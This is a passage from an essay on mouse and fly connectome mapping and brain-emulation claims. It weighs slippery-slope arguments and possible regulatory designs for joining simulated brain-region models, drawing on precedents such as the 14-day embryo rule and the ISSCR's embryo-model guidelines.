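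Published cell counts for the map vary because they include different kinds of cells. Bae and colleagues give more than 200,000 cells, but that figure includes many non-neuronal cells. They had separated 84,035 individual neurons, and Wang and colleagues report about 60,000 reconstructed excitatory neurons. The 84,035 neurons are about 0.12 per cent of those in a mouse brain, and fewer than 2 per cent of the 84,035 have proofread axons.

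The team placed the block where the primary visual cortex meets three higher visual areas, to include connections running both ways between them. The map therefore already contains some of the wiring that, according to recurrent processing theory, is essential for conscious vision.

### Seven doublings to the cortex

An entire mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS block, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Other estimates put the brain's volume nearer 420 cubic millimetres. The table assumes that the cortex takes up about a quarter of that volume.

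| Tissue | Volume in cubic millimetres | Doublings from 1 cubic millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| MICrONS block | About 1 | 0 |
| Planned hippocampus map | 10 | 3.3 |
| Whole cortex | 105 to 125 | 6.7 to 7.0 |
| Whole brain | 420 to 500 | 8.7 to 9.0 |

The hippocampus map would be almost halfway to the whole cortex if progress is counted by how many times the mapped volume has doubled. But the work depends on the volume, so the last doubling takes about as much work as all the earlier ones combined. Mapping the whole cortex would still leave three-quarters of the brain unmapped.

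### The hippocampus projects

The planned map covers the hippocampal formation, which is important for memory and navigation. Google Research says the map will cover 2 to 3 per cent of the mouse brain. The project is one of 11 in a $150 million programme run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Google Research contributes computing and analysis but receives no NIH money.

Harvard MCB's *Jeff Lichtman Awarded NIH BRAIN Initiative Grant to Map Entire Mouse Brain* put the main grant at $30 million. Despite the title, the grant is for mapping 10 cubic millimetres and demonstrating that the method could scale up to the rest of the brain. According to the summary in HigherGov's *Brain Connects*, the team will cut thicker slices than MICrONS did and photograph the surface of each one, then use a beam of ions to remove a thin layer and photograph the surface underneath.

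In spring 2025 the Trump administration cancelled this grant and a smaller Harvard grant for faster and cheaper connectomics. The grants had provided $3.3 million and $1.1 million the year before, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. They were among more than $3.2 billion in Harvard grants and contracts that the administration terminated or froze. Researchers at Princeton, Cambridge, the Allen Institute and Google were also working on the map. Harvard and Princeton had already begun building the microscopes.

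On 3 September 2025, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Harvard and ordered it to restore the university's funding. The White House immediately vowed to appeal (*Harvard Research Funding Will Resume, Government Signals*, Harvard Magazine). By October, Harvard had received payments on most of its lost funding, according to *A Majority of Frozen Federal Funding Has Been Restored, Harvard Says* (Niederhelman and Rai, 2025).

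Both connectomics grants seem to have been restored, so the cancellation disrupted the work but apparently didn't end it. ConductScience's *Jeff W Lichtman* lists awards of $3.7 million and $1.1 million for them in the 2025 fiscal year. HigherGov's record, last updated two days after the ruling, shows the main grant as ongoing until August 2028, with $21.5 million committed so far. The smaller one was due to finish in July 2026, according to NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS*. In September 2026, Google's connectomics researchers still described mapping a portion of the mouse brain as future work.

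### The cost of checking

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, published a plan for mapping the whole mouse brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives its main estimates. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole job could take up to 17 years.

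Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Spread over the brain's 70 million neurons, that is about three hours and $100 to $300 per neuron. MICrONS proofreaders needed much longer than three hours for a single axon. The average may still be realistic, because most of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum and many of those are small, but the comparison suggests that cortical neurons would cost more than average. If costs were proportional to volume, the cortex would account for about a quarter of the total, or $50–75 million for imaging and roughly $2–5 billion for proofreading.

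E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit organisation trying to make proofreading unnecessary, says proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of a project's cost. Its own cost table, adapted from Wellcome's report, implies about 86 to 95 per cent when the $800 million for lining up and tracing the images is included. Either way, cheaper proofreading would make more difference than cheaper microscopes. Without any proofreading, the table's total for the whole brain would be about $1.1 billion.

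E11 Bio's method, PRISM, makes neurons produce different combinations of marker proteins. These act as molecular barcodes, giving each neuron something like its own colour. If the software can't follow a fibre across a gap, it can look for a piece with the same colour on the other side. The researchers also make the tissue swell so that a light microscope can show details that would normally need an electron microscope. E11 Bio has tested PRISM on part of a mouse's hippocampus, but that is far from showing it works across a whole cortex.

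Computers can also do more of the correcting. In MICrONS, an automated system called NEURD made more than 164,000 edits. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that Google made its tracing system, PATHFINDER, faster and more accurate by including synthetic neurons in its training data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, so reconstructing them won't necessarily become as cheap.

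Wellcome proposed a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. Meeting that goal would require the largest map to double in volume every 11 to 17 months from the publication of MICrONS in 2025. The McGovern Institute at MIT also reports that researchers expect the mouse connectome to take another 10 to 15 years. These forecasts depend heavily on how quickly proofreading gets cheaper, so a good automated proofreader could allow the map to be finished much sooner.

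### What the companies want to do

Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, has a much shorter schedule. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross told M2now's *Flies In The Machine* that the team was collecting the wiring data and recordings it would need. Eon presented its fly in March 2026, so two years would mean early 2028.

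That seems very unlikely. Wellcome's estimate implies 100 microscope-years of imaging, so finishing the imaging in two years would take 50 electron microscopes and leave no time for anything else. Eon intends to use expanded tissue and a large array of microscopes, which might be faster, but it would still have to trace the neurons, check the tracing and turn the map into a working model.

Zetta AI aims to build mapping tools. Thomas Macrina founded the company after his doctorate in Sebastian Seung's laboratory at Princeton, and the company performs some of the most painstaking parts of the mapping process, according to Princeton University (2025). Seung Lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era* explains that the laboratory has stopped its own work on image analysis and is "passing the baton" to Zetta AI, which it expects to develop the AI needed to map a whole mouse brain. Seung has moved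 towards running models. *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain* (Vance, 2025) introduced his new venture, Memazing.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even a perfect connectome couldn't be run as a simulation on its own. It would show which weights Wᵢⱼ in the coupling equation are positive, negative or zero, because neurons without a synapse between them have no direct weight. The number and size of the synapses roughly indicate a connection's strength. But the map would reveal much less about Fᵢ, the rule by which neurons respond to their input.

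That rule depends partly on the channels in a neuron's membrane, which help determine how easily the neuron fires and in what pattern. Two neurons with the same shape and wiring could behave differently if their channels differ. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can also reconfigure a whole circuit without changing anything that a standard microscope would show, as Jain and Lichtman (2026) point out in *From Pixels to Minds*.

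The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. But Jain and Lichtman say that relating the worm's wiring to its behaviour has been much harder than people expected.

They suggest using AI to estimate the unknown connection strengths and cell properties by adjusting them until the simulated neurons behave like the recorded ones. MICrONS is well suited to this because it has recordings and wiring from the same mouse, and experts have matched 15,439 of the mapped neurons to their recorded activity by hand. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings often aren't enough to determine these values, since different settings can produce the same activity. Researchers may also have to stimulate or silence neurons and see what changes. The team expects maps to keep growing faster than recordings of single cells, so modellers of a whole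 cortex would have to infer most neurons' behaviour from their structure and molecules.

Some newer methods would record more of those molecules. One is LICONN, which images expanded tissue with light microscopes to show synapses and molecules together. HigherGov lists a $4.26 million grant to the Allen Institute for LICONN.

A partial map is also less complete near its edges, where a neuron could easily lose some of its branches. In a cube of 1 cubic millimetre, about 49 per cent of the tissue lies within a tenth of a millimetre of a face. That share falls to 25 per cent in a cube of 10 cubic millimetres and 12 per cent in one of 100 cubic millimetres.

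Enlarging the block helps less steadily with inputs from distant regions. When a fibre from the thalamus enters the MICrONS block, the map can show where it forms synapses but not which cell it came from or what other inputs that cell receives. A modeller has to invent the fibre's signals, as happened with the regions left out of the motor cortex simulation, and will have to do so until the map includes the thalamus.

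### The fly as a test case

Researchers have mapped the entire central nervous system of a fruit fly, so work on the fly can show how much a finished connectome helps modellers. The Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Google and other collaborators published the newest map on 3 September 2026. It contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and Januszewski and Jain describe it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The map has about twice as many neurons as MICrONS has separated, although a fly's brain would fit inside the MICrONS block many times over.

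Janelia Research Campus describes its *Male CNS Connectome* as the first finished connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, and experts have proofread and annotated it. In 2020, Google and its partners could offer only a checked map of half a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons.

Eon built its simulated fly from an earlier map, which covered a female's brain but not the nerve cord. In its video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Andregg (2026), who runs Eon, called it a "real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Andregg added that nobody knows what the fly experiences, but that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously.

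Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account, in which Eon joined models that other researchers had already published, much as the fifth laboratory would. The brain model, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, has about 140,000 simple neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the sending cell's probable neurotransmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. Eon also fed activity from a separate model of the fly's visual system into the brain model. The company admits that this input is somewhat "decorative" for now, because it has little effect on what the fly does.

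The brain model and a simulated body with 87 joints exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The brain model controls the joints indirectly. Eon picked a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from a fly's brain and used them as controls for actions such as turning, walking forward and grooming. Engineers set by hand how strongly some of these neurons affect the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The model can't learn, and it leaves out hormones and most effects of internal states such as hunger.

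Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed why a realistic walk proves little. They connected a simulation of the worm's 300-neuron connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly walked. According to a review of the team's paper, *The digital sphinx*, the training changed only the translating network, so the worm's wiring didn't have to suit a fly's body. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that a random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might also produce walking. Shiu, who now works at Eon, agreed that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

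This is a strong objection to using the video as evidence of an accurate brain. It is weaker against Shiu's original model, which had no body to train and could still predict some of the pathways from taste to feeding and from touch to grooming, mostly from wiring. Andregg's claim that the uploaded fly has "91% behavior accuracy" seems to come from this earlier work, not from a test of the fly in the video, because Eon Systems' *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* uses the same figure for how well the 2024 model matched real flies' neural responses.

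People who favour brain emulation also objected. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, wrote that he had warned the company not to say it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asks whether the model shows known signs of working memory, such as the pattern of activity that tracks which way a fly is facing. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for agreed standards of success. It would be useful to scramble the fly's wiring, leave everything else the same, and see which behaviours disappear.

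### Mapping the connections between regions

Eon had to guess some things because its map stopped at the neck. Andregg acknowledges that the team couldn't trace the neurons that drive the muscles. The new male connectome includes both the brain and the nerve cord, so a modeller can follow a neuron down from the brain and see which cells it reaches in the cord. The links from the nerve cord to the muscles would still need other data.

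A larger mouse connectome would do the same for the fifth laboratory. If four teams mapped the visual cortex, motor cortex, thalamus and prefrontal cortex in four different mice, each map would contain fibres that end at a cut face. Nobody could match the cut ends, because they come from different animals. The database behind the Fugaku simulation doesn't solve this, because it doesn't show which neurons each neuron actually connects to in one mouse.

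A connectome of one mouse's whole cortex would include the cells that the visual, motor and prefrontal regions connect to elsewhere in the cortex, but fibres to and from the thalamus would still be cut off at the edge. A map of the whole brain would include those connections too. *The mind of a mouse* proposes a whole-brain map that would show every projection from one area to another, and estimates that it would require about a million terabytes of data. Researchers who want the map mainly to build better models of single regions would also get the wiring needed to join those models.

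## Is permitting one region after another a slippery slope?

A regulator who permits work on single regions may therefore also make it easier to join them. People who worry about this often call it a slippery slope, but they use that name for two different arguments, one about logic and the other about how people and institutions behave.

For the four laboratories, the logical argument runs:

1. It is permissible to run the visual, motor, thalamic and prefrontal models separately.
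2. If a system is permissible, adding one connection or one small piece of a region can't make it impermissible.
3. A long series of such additions leads from the four separate models to a complete emulation of a mouse brain.
4. Therefore the emulation is permissible, and no line short of it is justified.

The causal argument runs:

1. It would be wrong to run a joined system that might suffer without taking precautions.
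2. Each permit for a region model makes it more likely that somebody will later run such a system.
3. That extra risk outweighs the good that the region models do.
4. Therefore the regulator should refuse the permits, even if every model is harmless by itself.

An enthusiast for brain emulation could use the logical argument to defend joining models of every region, and an opponent could use the causal argument to stop the work before it starts. The causal argument could also be right even if the logical one is confused.

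### One connection at a time

The logical argument is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. It follows that a million grains aren't a heap, but a million grains piled together clearly are.

The same reasoning works backwards. Suppose it would be wrong to run the complete emulation without precautions, and that if running a system is wrong, removing one connection never makes it acceptable. Removing every connection one at a time then leads to the conclusion that it is wrong to run the four separate models. So the reasoning can support permitting everything or banning everything, depending on where one starts. Anyone who thinks that the separate models are harmless and that the emulation might suffer has to reject the premise that removing one connection never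 makes the difference, even without knowing which connection does.

The premise seems true because each step changes so little. To take invented figures, suppose a regulator thinks there is no chance that the separate models are sentient and a 10 per cent chance that the finished system is, with 1,000 steps in between. An average step then adds a hundredth of a percentage point, which seems too small to matter. But if the regulator won't accept a total risk above 1 per cent, and the risk rises evenly, the work should stop after 100 steps. The next step would add no more risk than the one before it, but it would take the total over the limit.

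### Can something be borderline conscious?

In the example, a system is either sentient or not, and the regulator doesn't know which. But for some systems, neither answer might be correct. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues for this in *Borderline Consciousness, When It's Neither Determinately True nor Determinately False*. He lists four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp boundary divides what looks like a continuum, or some cases are indeterminate. He thinks that anyone who takes consciousness to be part of the natural world should reject the first three.

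Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have defended the opposite view, that consciousness has no borderline cases. Antony argues that our concept of a conscious state doesn't meet the conditions for conceiving of a borderline case. Simon contrasts consciousness with baldness. If a man is borderline bald, a competent speaker can see why from a description of the number and arrangement of his hairs. Simon thinks no such description is possible for consciousness, because we can conceive of a zombie, a creature physically identical to a conscious one but with no experience. Even a complete account of a creature's neurons would therefore never show a speaker that it was a borderline case, and Simon concludes that no creature is one.

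I don't think this settles the matter.

A materialist can accept that zombies are conceivable and attribute this to how people think about experience. Borderline states might then exist even though no description would let us recognise one. Simon's argument is more persuasive to someone who already doubts that experience is physical.

The logical argument fails on either view. If Antony and Simon are right, and the emulation is a subject while the separate models aren't, then one particular addition creates a subject, and the second premise is false at that step. If Schwitzgebel is right, the change is spread over many steps, but the final system still differs from the first. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he applies this idea to software, where ignition into a workspace might be only partial.

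### Small steps can have very different effects

In the earlier two-unit example, raising the coupling strength from 0 to 0.1 makes the pair's memory of its last input only about a tenth longer. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the memory's duration, and one more step of the same size makes it last forever. A regulator who had seen almost no change in the early steps would have had little warning of these later effects.

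Joined brain models could have thresholds too. Integrated information theory implies one at the point where the joined system has more integrated information than any of its parts, and the split-brain patient who kept a centimetre of fibres suggests another. A sudden change in activity needn't bring a sudden change in experience. But if the effects of the steps can differ this much, the fact that the last step was harmless is poor evidence that the next one will be.

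A line can be reasonable even if nobody knows exactly where the danger starts. A car at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 70, yet a country is better off with a speed limit, and drivers need a number they can follow. Mary Warnock chaired the British committee that recommended a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in laboratories. According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), she defended the limit partly because "everyone can count up to 14". She denied that her committee had picked the number at random. The committee could have chosen a slightly different day, but it had reasons for choosing one in that range.

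### How one permit could lead to the next

A bad argument can still influence a regulator. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman point out that actions in law and policy usually require justification, so slippery slopes there work primarily through arguments. A laboratory seeking a permit for a fifth region might argue that its model differs in no important way from the fourth, which the regulator approved last year. If officials find that hard to answer, the sorites argument may lead them to grant the permit.

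The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will make one you oppose. Even if someone could draw a principled line between the two decisions, the risk depends on whether the people in charge later are likely to draw it.

His approach implies a calculation. Suppose the four region models would do 10 units of good and a suffering joined system would do 200 units of harm (again, invented figures). Since 5 per cent of 200 is 10, the slope justifies refusing the permits only if they raise the probability of that system being built by more than 5 percentage points. If the probability is 40 per cent without the permits and 42 per cent with them, the slope does not justify refusing them.

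Volokh accepts that slippery slopes would be rare if voters and legislators were fully rational and had unlimited time and simple preferences, because an unpopular policy would stay unpopular. So anyone who predicts a slide needs to explain what would cause it. Four of the mechanisms he describes could apply to brain models.

One decision can make the next cheaper to carry out. Volokh's example is gun registration, which could make confiscation easier because the police would know whose houses to search. Permits for region models could work similarly, because a laboratory that can copy four finished models would only have to pay for coupling them. Connectomics offers some support, since the hippocampus project is partly meant to make the next, larger map easier. But no permit would reduce the multibillion-dollar cost of proofreading. Mapping may also get cheaper whatever a regulator decides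 about models, and the permits wouldn't be responsible for that fall in cost. Even so, this seems the most plausible of the four mechanisms, because software is so easy to copy.

Permits can also change attitudes. People sometimes infer that something is acceptable because the law allows it, and they might take a permit for a visual cortex model as an official finding that simulated brains feel nothing. Some campaigners hope for such effects. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban and saw a ban on assault weapons mainly as a way of getting the public used to regulation. The Transmitter describes the mouse mapping tools as preparation for eventually mapping a human brain, so some researchers have the later steps in mind, though wanting to map a brain doesn't imply being willing to run a simulation of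 one. The reaction to Eon's fly suggests that attitudes can also harden, since some of the sharpest criticism came from people who favour brain emulation.

A third mechanism is tolerance of small changes. Busy people ignore them, and those who object risk looking petty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist* gives the example of a neighbour whose vote depends on a ban on one type of rifle. He looks a bit extreme to anyone who doesn't expect the ban to lead to broader laws. An official who opposed adding one more visual area to a digital twin would look much the same. Model builders can add an area with far less notice than mappers can extend a map. Mapping doesn't proceed by small changes for long, because each doubling of the mapped volume is a much bigger job than the one before, and somebody has to approve the money, which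 gives other people a chance to notice.

Finally, a success can create political momentum by making a movement look strong to legislators, donors and activists. Projects with half-built microscopes are also hard to abandon. When the Trump administration cancelled the two Harvard connectomics grants, the university committed $250 million of its own money to research that had lost federal funding, and the mapping team looked into moving its grant elsewhere. Sebastian Seung, a collaborator, expected the university's money to last only for a limited time. But the cancellation is strong evidence against any steady slide, because a dispute that had nothing to do with brain models interrupted the field's most ambitious mouse project.

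### The 14-day rule

The limit on growing human embryos shows what can happen to a line over several decades. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the rule came from an American report of 1979 and the Warnock report of 1984, and Britain made it law in 1990. Researchers must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is an early sign of the body's axis, and after it forms, an embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock's committee considered both sentience and the emergence of a single individual, but didn't claim that an embryo suddenly gains moral status on day 14.

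At least a dozen countries wrote the rule into law, Scientific American reports. When the British law passed, nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for more than about a week. Two teams, at Cambridge and Rockefeller University, first reached the limit in 2016, so the rule had been British law for 26 years before it restricted any research.

Pressure to extend the limit then grew quickly. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) describes the debate in the working group. Members who wanted to keep the limit said that scientists had only just become able to study the second week of development and should first show the public what the original compromise had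 achieved. Most members favoured an extension because little is known about the weeks that follow. The group set no new limit and left the matter to case-by-case review in countries where the law allows such research and the public broadly supports it.

The British regulator and the Health Council of the Netherlands have both recommended a 28-day limit. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended 30 days, which would let researchers study how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes. Under its proposal, each project would also need its own time limit, enforceable as a condition of its licence. A 2017 workshop at the council had found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from longer experiments. Britain's legal limit is still 14 days, and the ISSCR's 2021 position has not changed.

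Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, criticizes this history in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She notes that scientists began calling for an extension once it seemed feasible to pass the limit, and she asks whether the rule was ever a moral constraint. She also thinks the benefits are speculative and are promised by the people who stand to gain most. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute welcomes the proposal, provided that review is robust.

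Smajdor's point about timing also applies to brain models. A ban on emulating a whole mouse brain would be easy to agree on now, when nobody can do it, and early obedience would be little evidence of how the ban would hold up once laboratories could. But the history doesn't fit the causal argument well. The law has survived ten years of pressure since scientists reached the limit, and supporters of an extension point to particular medical benefits rather than to the similarity between day 14 and day 15. The public also still seems to want limits. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes a consultation with more than 200 people. Most of those at its citizens' summit wanted a fixed legal limit, though they disagreed about where to put it, and participants treated sentience and the ability to feel pain as a red line.

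### A distinction between parts and wholes that failed

The ISSCR's rules for embryo models are a closer parallel to a region-by-region rule. Researchers grow these models from stem cells to imitate an early embryo. In 2021 the society divided them into two classes. Integrated models contained the cell types of both the embryo itself and its supporting tissues, such as the trophoblast, which helps form the placenta. They needed full review by a specialised committee. Non-integrated models imitated only some parts of an embryo, and researchers normally just had to report them. The society reasoned that a model with missing parts couldn't be expected to develop much further.

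Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Stem cell-based embryo models*, explain why this classification stopped working. Some models could form organised, embryo-like structures without any trophoblast. Some "non-integrated" models developed complex structures in response to chemical signals that the missing tissues would normally supply. The classes were based on which parts a model contained, but its development depended partly on what it received from outside.

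In August 2025 the society dropped the distinction and adopted the changes that Clark and colleagues had proposed:

| Type of human embryo model | Rule in 2021 | Rule since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting tissue only | Exempt | Exempt |
| Flat, patterned colonies of stem cells | Report only | Exempt |
| Three-dimensional, with some or all supporting tissue missing | Report only | Full review |
| Three-dimensional, with the main supporting tissues | Full review | Full review |

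Researchers now have to justify any organised three-dimensional embryo model, explain why a simpler one wouldn't do, and set a time limit. According to ISSCR (2025), the 2025 update changed only the section on embryo models, so the 2021 guidance on brain organoids still applies.

A region-by-region rule could fail in the same way. A regulator might approve a detailed model of cortex because it has no thalamus, and the laboratory might then feed it realistic thalamic signals from a file or a short program. The model would still count as a single region, just as the embryo models still counted as non-integrated. The embryo rule took four years to correct even with an active international society watching the field, and no comparable body seems to be watching brain models.

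But when the ISSCR corrected its rule, it made review stricter for most of the models it reclassified and looser for the flat colonies. Someone who expects each permission to lead to a larger one wouldn't predict that. PET's *Complexity without ethics*, a commentary from a British charity, credits the old distinction with clarity and some consensus.

The new rule still has a gap like the one in the fifth laboratory's case. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, point out that a research programme could develop a trophoblast organoid and a model of the womb's lining under separate protocols, both exempt from specialised review, before anyone proposed to combine them with an embryo model. Lewis and Holm don't object to the separate pieces, but they want researchers to tell a committee about the plan to combine them, which is roughly what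 a rule about coupling would require.

### The cost of refusing harmless models

Some ethicists accept that a line may move. The Nuffield Council's 2025 briefing describes the idea of the 14-day rule as a "fence", a place to stop, look at new evidence and decide deliberately whether to go on. On this view, a regulator who never moved a line would be ignoring what scientists had learned since it was drawn. By the same reasoning, if better evidence showed that a certain kind of coupling between brain models was harmless, regulators would have no good reason to keep forbidding it. New evidence could also support stricter limits, as it did for embryo models.

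This defence works only if people stop at the limit long enough to examine the evidence. The briefing warns that even a short extension could damage public trust, because people who fear a slippery slope might take it as proof that they were right. The defence is also stronger if someone outside the laboratories judges the evidence, for the reason Smajdor gives.

The losses from refusing harmless region models would include research on Parkinson's disease and perhaps the chance to replace some experiments on living mice. Volokh calls this kind of loss the "slippery slope inefficiency", which occurs when people reject something they agree is useful because they fear what others will do next. A blanket refusal might also push the work to countries with no rule, where nobody would know which models had been joined.

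Volokh suggests that a firm limit on later steps can make a first step safer. A constitutional right to own guns, for example, lets gun owners accept modest regulation with less fear of confiscation. People who worry about joined brains would have less reason to oppose a visual cortex model if its permit didn't cover connecting it to anything else. The region-by-region rule gives them no such assurance, so their opposition to harmless models is more reasonable than it looks.

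## How could a rule cover connections as well as parts?

A permit that didn't allow connections would give the public more assurance, but the regulator would still have to decide which connections to authorise later. It could require a permit for each connection, limit what an assembled system may contain, step in when a system starts doing something associated with consciousness, or weigh each project's likely harm against its benefits. A good test of each design is whether it requires someone to examine the fifth laboratory's system before it runs, but exempts the coarse models that represent a whole brain as 90 regions with a few numbers each.

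### A permit for each connection

Under a coupling permit, the regulator asks whether activity from one model reaches another while both run. Whoever connects the models has to apply, so the duty falls on the fifth laboratory rather than the four that built them. The permit would have to specify the direction and strength of each connection, and whether that strength can change. Otherwise the laboratory could get permission for a coupling strength of 0.1 and then raise it to 0.9, a change that made a large difference in the earlier two-unit example.

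This design would apply to the fifth laboratory's system, which has up to 12 one-way connections. It would also apply to the 90-region models, which have up to 8,010 each, so the set of models for 6,986 people could need almost 56 million permits. The regulator could issue a single permit for all models built to the same plan, but that would still mean paperwork for models that hardly anyone thinks could feel something.

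The design would miss systems that weren't made by coupling separate models. The builders of the Fugaku simulation made its many regions as one model, and a laboratory that gradually extends its visual model doesn't couple anything either. The design would also miss two models that affect each other only through a simulated body, unless the rule counted indirect routes as connections.

### A limit on the assembled system

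A rule could limit the whole running system, whether it grew gradually or someone joined it from pieces. Whoever runs the system would report what it contains, even if other people built all the parts. The difficulty is choosing what to limit.

Neurons are easy to count, but their number is a poor guide to whether a model could have experiences. On his website, aleph.se, Sandberg describes a simulation by Eugene Izhikevich with 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain has. Its connections were random and were regenerated whenever the computer needed them, so the simulation could not have had a realistic architecture. Sandberg worries more about CyberChild, Rodney Cotterill's model with just 21 neurons in each region, because its many regions formed a fairly complex network that was more like an organism.

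If the regulator set the limit at a million neurons, about as many as a bee has, the rule would prohibit Izhikevich's simulation and Spaun but permit CyberChild. It might also permit the fifth laboratory's system, since the visual, motor and thalamic models described earlier have about 254,000 neurons in total.

The 90-region models would pass because they contain no individual neurons. But if the regulator limited the share of the brain that a system may cover, they would be among the first to fail, because they cover the whole brain.

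### A trigger based on what the system does

A regulator could instead watch for functions that theories of consciousness treat as important, such as sustained feedback, broadcast and regulated arousal. Participants at the Asilomar meeting suggested a similar approach for organoids.

To test for sustained feedback, the laboratory would send a pulse into one model and measure whether activity returns to it through the others, and for how long. To test for broadcast, it would show the visual model a pattern and check whether the motor, thalamic and prefrontal models all then carry information about it. Regulated arousal would mean that some component switches the whole system between a responsive state and an unresponsive one, which is close to the criterion in Birch's brainstem rule. The laboratory would report the results, and an inspector with a copy of the software could repeat the tests.

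Functions can also appear without anyone intending them. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) gives the example of Perceiver, an AI architecture whose designers unintentionally implemented some elements of a global workspace. A rule based only on a laboratory's aims would not have covered this case.

Testing what a system does requires running it, so if the joined models could suffer, the test might make them suffer. The laboratory could reduce this risk, but not remove it, by starting with very short runs at low coupling strengths and stopping as soon as a trigger appeared. Nobody knows where to set the thresholds. A detailed visual model running alone might exceed a strict threshold for feedback, since the links between its visual areas form loops. Supporters of recurrent processing theory might think that was correct, but it would restrict much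 of what the region-by-region rule permits.

A purely functional trigger would also apply to many of the 90-region models, because researchers tune them to match the coordinated activity of real brains. An inspector who looked only at that activity might find these models more brain-like than the fifth laboratory's half-finished assembly.

### Weighing harm against benefit

Butlin and Lappas would weigh the expected benefits of any proposal to develop a conscious AI system against its risks. The benefits, especially knowledge that could protect future AI systems, must be substantial. The risks to the system, and the risk that careless people will copy it, should be low, though larger benefits can justify larger risks. If a regulator applied this test, the laboratory would submit its plan to a committee, which would estimate how likely the system is to suffer, how badly, and what researchers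 would learn from the experiment.

This design is the most flexible. The committee could approve a short run of the four joined models to study Parkinson's disease but refuse to let a company run a million copies as a product. It could approve the 90-region models quickly.

But Butlin and Lappas admit that nobody can accurately quantify these harms and benefits, so they use rough rules, such as being very reluctant to approve large-scale deployment. The comparison is also lopsided, because an applicant can describe a disease and the patients who have it, while the possible harm falls on something that may not exist. And a committee can only weigh the projects submitted to it, so this design needs one of the others to determine who must apply.

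| Design | What the regulator measures | Who reports | Four joined models | 90-region models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling permit | Activity passing between models | Whoever connects them | Caught | Caught |
| Limit on neurons | Size of the running system | Whoever runs it | Probably missed | Not caught |
| Limit on share of brain | Regions covered | Whoever runs it | Depends on the limit | Caught |
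| Functional trigger | Feedback, broadcast, arousal | Whoever runs it, after tests | Caught if the coupling works well | Many caught |
| Harm-benefit review | Expected suffering and benefit | Whoever proposes the project | Depends on the purpose | Approved, after an application |

### Adding fidelity and feedback

What separates the two test cases is fidelity, meaning how closely a model reproduces what happens inside each region. Both systems have several regions and feedback between them, but only the fifth laboratory's has much going on within each region. Fidelity isn't enough by itself, because a very accurate visual model that sends its output one way to a motor model is still much like two separate models. So a rule could require review of any running system that meets both of these conditions:

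- It represents individual neurons, or predicts their activity, in two or more regions.
- Activity that leaves one of those regions can return to it through another, whether directly or through a simulated body.

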